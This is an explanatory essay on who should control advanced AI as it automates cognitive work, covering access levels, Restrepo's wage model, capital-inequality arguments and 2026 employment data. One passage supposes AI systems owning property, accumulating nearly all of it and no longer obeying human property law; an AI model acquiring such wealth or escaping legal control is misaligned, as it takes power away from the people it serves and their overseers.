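# If AI Takes Over Cognitive Work, Who Should Control It? Concentrated Control and Broad Access to Advanced AI

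## Cognitive work, power and access to AI: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as writing, programming, analysing figures and planning. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems and decide who may use them. Economists, AI researchers and writers on politics disagree about whether that arrangement should last if AI comes to do much of the work people are now paid to do. Some want only a few organisations to control the most capable systems because of the harm these systems could do. Others think such concentrated control is the danger, because employers and governments may no longer have to listen to people whose work nobody needs.

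AI already does a large part of the work inside the companies that build it. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was producing 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code (Simon Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had used one of its models to cut the cost of serving users by 20%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The next stage would be automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement saying that those companies believe they could be close to it (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier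 Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### Two steps that can fail separately

The argument that AI's effect on cognitive work matters for power as well as jobs has two steps. The first is an economic claim that AI will sharply lower the value of human cognitive labour. The second is a political claim that this fall in value changes who should control AI. People tend to treat the two as one claim, but it is possible to accept either and reject the other.

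Cognitive labour is work, paid or unpaid, that people do mainly by thinking, such as analysing, writing, programming, deciding or persuading. An accountant does it when she prepares a tax return, and so does a parent working out the household budget. AI's effect on the value of this work depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one reduces the need for the other, as a dishwashing machine reduces a restaurant's need for people to wash dishes. They are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as a better oven makes a skilled baker's time worth more.

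Machines have usually ended up complementing people, and new jobs have replaced old ones. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect a different outcome this time, which is that the large AI companies are trying to surpass humans in every area, while earlier inventors were not. Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, the work that people do. If they reach it, capital (the machines, software and buildings that earn income for their owners) can substitute for labour in general, not only in particular trades. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts by assuming the extreme case, in which human work has almost no market value at most tasks that now earn a wage.

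Economists track such a change through the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work rather than from property. If a café has £100 left after paying for beans and milk, and £55 goes to wages, its labour share is 55%. The LessWrong essay gives roughly the same figure for the whole economy today. A fall would matter politically because capital is distributed far less equally than the ability to work. It would matter even if AI companies competed fiercely and made little profit. The gains might then go to chip makers or to the businesses that buy AI services, but they would still go to owners of capital.

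Whether the economic step is true remains open. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records a July 2026 warning by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They did not forecast that human work would lose its value. Two of the organisers, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson, treated the outcome as open to influence. Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined", and Brynjolfsson urged developers to build AI that complements people. A month earlier, half of the 16 leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey had expected no net change in jobs from AI, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The survey is limited evidence against the economic step, because the number of jobs can hold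 steady while workers' pay and bargaining power fall.

Some kinds of work might also keep their price whatever AI can do. The LessWrong essay names licensed professions such as law and medicine, whose members will defend their positions hard, and work such as care, where customers want a person. And AI may turn out less capable than its makers hope, a possibility Rose Hadshar allows for in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She reports that leading AI researchers see an even chance of AI being able to automate all human tasks by 2047, and that several company heads expect AGI within a few years.

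Hadshar offers a mechanism for the political step. Besides needing to win elections, democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies came to provide most of the state's revenue, that reason would disappear. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two writers on AI, call the resulting neglect the "intelligence curse". Strikes would lose their force too, since nobody would have valuable labour to withhold. Leaders of large projects have also had to persuade many workers that the project was at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with a workforce of AI systems. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

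One can accept the whole economic step and still doubt this. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, above all the elderly. They see no reason why these transfers must end. They also understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than the goodwill of the wealthy, so their point is a real objection but not a refutation. Even if people do lose bargaining power, it does not follow that different people should control AI. Someone might prefer another remedy, such as a legal claim on the income.

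The question of who controls AI could arise even if the value of work does not collapse. Wages might hold up well while one company automates AI research first and pulls far ahead of everyone else, which Hadshar treats as a separate route to concentrated power. The LessWrong essay argues that automation alone would shift power from workers to owners, even with many rival AI developers. If that is right, breaking up the leading company would address its dominance but do almost nothing about the shift from workers to owners.

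### Who can withdraw access

Three technical terms often come up in disputes about access to AI. Compute is the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model and modify it, whether or not its developer approves. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing when better ones are built.

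Developers can release a model to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, distinguishes seven levels of release, but four are enough for most of the arguments about power.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company only | The developer's own staff | The developer |
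| Chosen partners | Organisations that the developer selects | The developer, partner by partner |
| Paid public access | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | The developer, for one customer or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights and has enough compute | Nobody, once copies have spread |

At every level short of open weights, a government with legal authority over the developer can also order it to cut people off.

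Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, as Hadshar notes, so the best model on sale may not be the best one in use. Release to chosen partners is often a step towards wider release. A developer may give outside auditors full access first, then admit larger groups while watching for faults. Where general release of a capability is unsafe, Hadshar suggests giving it to several trusted bodies, such as auditors and the US Congress, so that no single holder gets far ahead of the rest.

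Customers with paid public access use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means adjusting it with further training. Customers do not receive the model's weights in any of these cases. A model offered on these terms is called a closed model, and its developer can watch how people use it, refuse requests, change it overnight or retire it.

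An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists losing the ability to monitor use or revoke access among the reasons developers give for keeping models closed.

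"Nobody" in the last row of the table needs some qualification. Running the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute, which Tse and colleagues expect to limit who can misuse them. It also limits who can benefit from them. Most people and firms would have to rent the machines, and according to the LessWrong essay, the supply of advanced chips and large data centres depends on a handful of companies. A user whose cloud provider closes her account still has the weights but may have nothing to run them on.

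### Use, control and ownership

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants everyone to share fairly in the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" (quoted in The Manila Times, 2026). He was right to list these separately. Use means being able to run a model, control means being able to decide what it does and who runs it, and ownership here means receiving the income it earns.

A freelance translator who pays a monthly subscription for a closed frontier model, for example, has use of the model but no control or ownership of it. The model drafts her translations of manuals and contracts, and she finishes in a morning what used to take three days. The developer decides which texts the model will refuse, what next year's version will be like and whether to keep selling to her country. Because the developer owns the model, it receives her subscription money, and if her clients start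 sending their contracts straight to the model, it will also receive the fees she used to earn.

If she moves to an open-weight model, she gains control over her own copy, which nobody else can alter or take back. She still has no share of the income from AI in general and no say over what the leading companies build next. Conversely, a pensioner whose fund holds shares in an AI company receives part of its profits, though he may never have used a model and has no practical say in how the company runs.

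Use is a matter of degree. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies access to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It considers whether a person can get an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many she can run at once. The number matters because running many agents is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. The translator with one subscription and a law firm with ten thousand agents both "have access to AI", but if their agents negotiate with each other, she should expect to lose. How much people can do with AI also depends on skill, money and language, so a model may be on sale in a place where few people can make much use of it. A policy could therefore give everyone nominal access and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

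Ownership also comes in degrees, which Trammell and Ho rank by how much control over capital comes with the income. A citizen who receives a cash payment from the state can influence companies only as a voter, through taxes and regulation. A citizen who holds voting shares in a company can also vote at its meetings, and keeps receiving dividends if it moves abroad.

### Four positions

Most proposals about who should hold advanced AI belong to one of four positions, though many people hold more than one.

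One argument for keeping control of advanced AI narrow is safety. Hadshar sets out, without endorsing, the case that a sole developer would have no rivals pressing it to skimp on precautions, and that abilities such as help with making biological weapons would not be widely available. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also worries that attackers may gain more than defenders from open model weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

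Some argue for spreading AI capability widely to balance power. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter from a group of companies, argues that competition keeps AI's gains from concentrating in a few hands, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* goes further and favours tools that let ordinary people train their own models and run them on affordable hardware.

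*Slow everyone.* On this view, no company or country can safely slow down alone, so they must do it together. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the employees' statement, whose signers ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Some of them want the slowdown itself.

Some proposals would share the income from AI, whoever controls the models. The state could pay every citizen a basic income, hold shares in a public fund and distribute the dividends, or give each person shares of their own. Supporters can leave open how many organisations should run frontier models, because their aim is for people to be able to live well without selling their labour.

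## What happens to wages if computers can do all work

Employers would still pay people to work even if computers could do every job, according to a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025), written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, calculates what people would earn in a competitive economy under that assumption. Average wages in the model end up higher than before AI, but nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

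Since May 2025 Restrepo has been on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, one of the companies with the most to gain from such an economy. He discloses this on the paper's first page. Anyone can check his algebra, so the connection matters mostly for his choice of assumptions.

### From two premises to a sum

Restrepo's first premise is that AGI arrives, in a precise sense: for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute will do it. Write α for the compute needed to replace one unit of a person's work at a given task. If people supply L units of labour to the task and computers supply Q units of compute, then

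work done = L + Q/α

Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's time takes 5 units of compute. In one hour, three accountants and 10 units of compute can then do five hours' worth of accounting. Some tasks may have a very large α, the amount of compute needed to replace an hour of human work, so automating them would be possible but wasteful. AGI in this model is a method for turning compute into work, and an economy can have the method long before it has enough compute to use it everywhere.

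The premise covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human. Restrepo's example of the second kind is therapy. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, has perfect knowledge of the patient and never tires, and he doubts that many patients would still insist on a person. He assumes that enough extra compute can make up for any lack of human touch.

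His second premise is that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. He puts the world's capacity at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so as the economy grows, either the amount of this work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. He suggests food, shelter, energy, logistics, science and national defence as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. These are guesses, and the line between the two kinds depends on what people will want in future.

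Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work. Suppose they did everything except grow food. As compute expanded, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but the same amount of food, so the price of food would rise. By the first premise, farming requires only a finite amount of compute, so it would eventually be worth using compute to automate it. Computers may never take over work that isn't a bottleneck, such as poetry readings, because its price need not rise in this way.

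Once computers do at least part of every task, an hour of a person's work and its compute equivalent become interchangeable. If the accountant leaves, 5 units of compute fill the gap exactly. One can therefore convert all human labour into units of compute, call the total H, and add it to Q. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output, so

output = A × (Q + H)

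where A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Any supplementary work that only people do adds a further term, which is smaller than the same people's labour would be worth at its full compute cost.

This sum is the main result. In an economy without AGI, a bigger stock of machines makes each worker more productive, and pay rises as a result. In Restrepo's limit, the contributions of compute and workers only add together, so more compute raises output without changing what each worker contributes.

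### Pay equals the compute a worker saves

A worker whose labour replaces 5 units of compute adds 5 to the total in the brackets, and so adds 5 × A to output. In a competitive market, her wage equals the output she adds. If she can do several tasks, she earns the most from the one that would take the most compute to replace, because doing it frees the most compute for other uses.

People in supplementary jobs earn less than this. A hotel keeps human receptionists because their pay is below the cost of the compute that would replace them. If their pay rose above that cost, the hotel would automate the desk. Such jobs may be secure and pleasant, but they cannot provide steadily rising wages.

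An invented example illustrates the effect on the labour share. Suppose replacing all the workers in a town would take 80 units of compute, and each unit produces £1,000 a day. The workers together receive £80,000 a day however much compute the town has. With 20 units, the town produces £100,000 a day and the workers receive 80% of it. With 720 units, they receive 10% of £800,000, and with 7,920 units, they receive 1% of £8 million.

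Restrepo argues that this pay should exceed what workers earned before AGI. A small group of workers with the same mix of skills as everyone else could always work in a "no-AGI zone", using the old methods and producing what they used to produce. If the new economy paid the group less than that output was worth, employers could profit by setting up such zones, so, on this argument, total wages cannot fall below their old level. Wages in a particular trade still can, and some people may lose badly while others gain more.

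Restrepo extends the model by letting compute also do scientific research. Output then grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. Better technology also makes each unit of labour more productive, so his equation implies that wages keep rising in this version, while the labour share still shrinks towards zero.

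### How much compute it would take

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, the labour share can be no larger than

H / (Q + H)

which is the human part of all the computing power, human and artificial, in the economy. Restrepo gives the capacity of a human brain as 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second in one place and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. At 10¹⁶, 8 billion people come to H = 8 × 10²⁵.

His figure of 10²¹ for today's computers is 80,000 times smaller, so it sets practically no limit on the labour share. If compute doubled every year, it would overtake H after about 16 years.

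Newer figures imply a shorter wait. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases this comparison on the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, so the chips sold could together perform about 4 × 10²² per second at peak.

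| Total compute, Q (operations a second) | What the figure represents | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Restrepo's figure for current computers | 99.999% |
| 4 × 10²² | AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 99.95% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | Computers equal to all human brains | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | Illustration | 7% |
| 10²⁹ | Illustration | 0.08% |

Q needs to grow 2,000-fold from 4 × 10²² to match H. That would take 11 years if the stock of compute doubles annually, about 8 years if it grows 2.6-fold annually (the latest rate for computing capacity listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026), and 7 years if it triples annually, as it did in 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, but counting only those would delay the match by about a year at most.

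The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters far more. With annual tripling, the crossing comes after 5 years if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and after 11 years if it performs 10¹⁸. H actually depends on how much compute an AI system needs to do a person's job, which could be far more or far less than a brain uses.

The cost of computing capacity is another reason to distrust these dates. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, after growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, it would exceed the world's current output in around nine years. So either AI makes the whole economy much larger along the way, or chips improve much faster than they have so far, or the growth of compute slows long before Q reaches H. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that inventing AGI would not by itself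 push the labour share towards zero, because somebody would still have to build thousands of times more computing capacity than exists now.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply to fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A barrister may type faster than her secretary and still gain by employing him, because typing would take time she could spend in court. By the same reasoning, even if AI is better than people at everything, it should be used for what it does best, leaving the rest to people.

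In Restrepo's model, people do specialise in the tasks that would need the most compute, but computers don't stay out of those tasks. A barrister leaves typing to someone else because her hours are limited, whereas the supply of compute keeps growing. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything else, so it would be worth using computers for it too.

Restrepo adds that Ricardo never showed both trading partners must specialise. When one country is much larger, it may produce both goods, and its costs then set the price of each. In this comparison, the AI economy is the large country. People keep a comparative advantage and can always find work worth doing, but they have to sell that work at the price set by the cost of compute.

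### What the premises leave out

The economists Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) respond in *Discussion*, published in the conference volume. They admire the model but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does.

Thompson and colleagues' best point is that his proof that total wages rise compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers at all. Today's workers already use a great many, and Thompson and colleagues find it unclear whether going from partial to full automation would help them. They cite research by Thompson and the economist David Autor showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The no-AGI zone is also less convincing if the comparison starts from today's economy, because its members would need computers to carry on as they do now and would have to outbid the AI economy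 for them.

The same difficulty arises with anything else in limited supply. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if production also needs scarce land, energy or minerals, since people in the zone would have to compete for those as well. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. But wages alone could fall, which would leave a worker who owns no land worse off.

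Some customers may also prefer a person, however good the machine is. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, where spectators pay to watch human struggle. They show that growth could continue without limit even if computers never took over such work. The effect on wages depends on how people spend their money as they grow richer. If they spend a steadily larger share on human company, care and performers, this work becomes a bottleneck that more compute cannot remove, and the labour share need not vanish. Restrepo's first premise excludes that case. His therapist example gives a reason to think it uncommon, but he offers no evidence about what people would buy.

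Finally, the economy may be a long way from this limit, and much can happen to workers before then. Restrepo describes two extreme routes. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Workers have time to move, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but knowledge of how to automate is lacking, each discovery takes effect at once. Workers whose skills remain scarce earn a large premium until computers can do the last of their tasks, at which point their pay drops to the compute-equivalent level.

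Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, perhaps developing very slowly. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. Epoch AI's figures show that the stock of AI chips has still grown very fast since then, but much of that growth came from spending more money, so cost remains a problem.

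They also raise the possibility that the owners of AI systems could become rich enough to dominate politics, and might then arrange for workers to receive less than they add to output. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full amount.

### Who would receive the rest

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. But the effect on inequality depends on who owns the companies' shares.

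In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel took up this question in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. Like most economists, they think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit of it earned less and workers' wages rose, which kept the share of income going to capital between about 20% and 40%.

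They compare capital to wells in a desert. A few families who own all the water can charge a lot for it, but if they keep digging until water is abundant, the price collapses and everyone else benefits. Advanced AI and robots would be different, because however many there were, a shortage of human workers wouldn't limit their usefulness. Capital would become a substitute for labour, and its share of income would rise towards 100%.

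This agrees with Restrepo's result. Trammell and Patel also accept that people might still work and earn very high wages, but they estimate the inequality that would follow, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If nearly all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mixture of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest they could find for any country in any year is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

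People hold different mixtures of assets, though. Poorer Americans have much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Shares would gain far more value, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%. That distribution gives a coefficient of about 0.9 or higher. Ownership is even more concentrated in fast-growing private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich continued to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, inequality would keep rising. They conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could stop the rise.

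Poor countries would lose as well. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines for their underused workers to operate. If machines could run without workers, a country with plenty of labour and little capital could no longer grow this way.

### Three replies

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in *AI and the Human Condition* that a world in which robots can do everything sounds wonderful for everyone, whoever owns the robots. He also doubts that people would run out of work. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and the people who left it found jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Above all, he thinks "humans want humans", in art and podcasts as much as in love.

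His farming example is weak support, because the machines that replaced farm workers could not do the jobs those workers moved to. The claim about human company is stronger. Trammell and Patel say that full automation, as they mean it, can happen even if machines do not take every job, provided that buyers do not rapidly shift their spending towards human-made versions as machine-made ones become plentiful. Ben Thompson expects buyers to make that shift, citing his own experience and the modest popularity of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video. His evidence is thin, but Trammell and Patel also have little evidence for the opposite view.

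The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital will end up with all income, though its share could grow. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share can fall to zero only under one of two extreme conditions: capital and labour are perfect substitutes, or capital accumulates for ever. Investors keep adding capital only while the return covers what they require for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus the value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value each year, the return has to stay above 33% for accumulation to continue, however much capital already exists. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

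Albrecht goes too far when he says that labour would be worthless if it had a perfect substitute. In Restrepo's model, compute and labour become perfect substitutes, yet wages remain positive. Albrecht's objection to endless accumulation is much better, and it also counts against Restrepo, who assumes that compute grows without limit and never asks whether investors would pay for it. But the political worry does not depend on labour's share of income reaching zero, since a fall to 20% would already leave most people with far less economic power. Albrecht himself calls a change of that size transformative. He disagrees more sharply about the remedy, because he expects a tax on capital to end up lowering wages.

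The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises and calls it "basic math". He objects to their unstated premises that people would still own the capital and control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that property rights would survive such an upheaval. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly all of it, so how shares were divided among human families would hardly matter. Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still obeying the property law of 2025.

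Mowshowitz is less troubled by inequality itself. He would happily let someone else own a galaxy if he were a thousand times richer and did not age. But he worries that great wealth turns into power, and that people without capital would have to live on public or private charity once their work had no value. He and Restrepo disagree on the last point. In Restrepo's model, the no-AGI zone guarantees that workers as a group earn at least what they did before, if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If AI also competes with people for land and energy, the guarantee no longer holds, and someone with only labour to sell could earn less than the cost of living.

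## What has happened to paid cognitive work by late 2026

By the middle of 2026, American employers were hiring fewer young people for the kinds of jobs that AI does well, but they had not laid off office workers en masse. Base pay had barely responded. This evidence is relevant to whether employers have begun to need people's thinking less, but it can't be used to test Restrepo's model, which describes a much later stage.

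### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using existing estimates of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, and nursing aides are not.

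They then compared workers of the same age. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. If each side had started with 100 young workers, there would now be 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The headline figure of 19% therefore measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, and about half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs.

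An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), gave a relative fall of 16%, but it compared jobs within the same firm, so a cut in hiring across a whole firm would not count as an effect of AI exposure. The simpler comparison in the 2026 version gives 15% for July 2025, which means the gap widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months. The new version's within-firm estimates still point to a decline among young workers, though their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

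Experienced workers show no comparable gap. If falling demand for insurance or software were the cause, 45-year-olds in those occupations should have suffered too. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than pushing more of them out. The share of workers leaving their jobs, whether by resignation or dismissal, has fallen since 2022. Among young workers, it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

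The employment figures also differ depending on whether AI substitutes for workers or complements them. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the tasks over or work through them with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations). Where people mostly work with the model, there was no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job. The evidence for the part about teachable knowledge is weak, because that pattern is no longer statistically significant once the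 economists control for education.

### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's effects are hard to measure because of when it was released. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology firms were about to reverse their pandemic hiring, and many offices had gone remote, which may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to their result. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018, and adjusted for one explanation at a time.

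| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 |
| Share of the occupation's workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three together | −8 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have made recent graduates less attractive to employers, in which case AI had a smaller effect. Or AI may replace what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot cleanly separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

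The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Exposed jobs did well in 2020, when people could do many of them from home, and their relative position improved by about 13 points before falling by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 left young workers in exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The decline also continued after interest rates had started to come down, when the effects of a temporary shock should have faded.

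A bigger worry is that ADP's customers may not resemble the rest of the country, because the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew by only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample, and the true change could have been zero in the government survey. Census Bureau research using administrative records finds a similar pattern by age and industry, so the ADP result is probably not just an oddity of one company's clients. But 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect.

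### Graduate unemployment did not jump

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did not find higher unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, although one might expect it if firms are hiring fewer beginners. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind America's official unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree, no higher one, and were no longer enrolled. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

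The unemployment rate among young graduates did not spike. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree, the two groups Fairlie and Wu used to account for the general state of the economy. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted these "sidelined unemployed". Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. When they examined unemployment by type of occupation, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

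Much of the apparent conflict with the payroll study arises because the two sources measure different things. If a graduate who hoped to become a junior programmer manages a shop instead, the payroll records show one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation and perhaps one more in a less exposed occupation. The household survey counts her as employed either way. The ADP figures imply little extra unemployment, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss and left total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds only 2% lower. The decline has also been gradual since late 2022, so it would already have affected some of the earlier summers in Fairlie and Wu's comparison.

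Their second comparison group is also a problem, because young people without degrees work as receptionists, clerks and customer service staff, jobs AI can partly do. The payroll study found that exposed jobs also shrank in occupations with few graduates. If AI hurts both groups, comparing them will hide some of the effect. The same objection applies to *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank. It treats the three-year rise in unemployment among both young graduates and young non-graduates as a sign that AI is probably not responsible.

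The two studies still do not fully agree. Exposed occupations employed more than half of the young workers in the ADP sample in 2022. If hiring for those occupations had weakened as much nationally, a comparison of young graduates with older ones should show some sign of it. The household survey is small and could miss a modest rise, but its result is another reason to think that the ADP sample overstates the national change. It also counts against the prediction by Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years.

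Some employers that use AI heavily are hiring more entry-level workers. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), an NPR story, cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms spending most on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The economist Anders Humlum takes this as evidence against the gloomier accounts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a firm that is already growing has the money to buy AI and a reason to hire. Such firms might also be winning business from rivals that then hire fewer people.

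### A shortfall without layoffs

Slower hiring can mean that many jobs are never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report puts the number of white-collar jobs in America at about 31.9 million. If the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, it would be about 33.4 million, so 1.5 million jobs are "missing". The researchers write that firms never hired these workers, which agrees with the payroll records.

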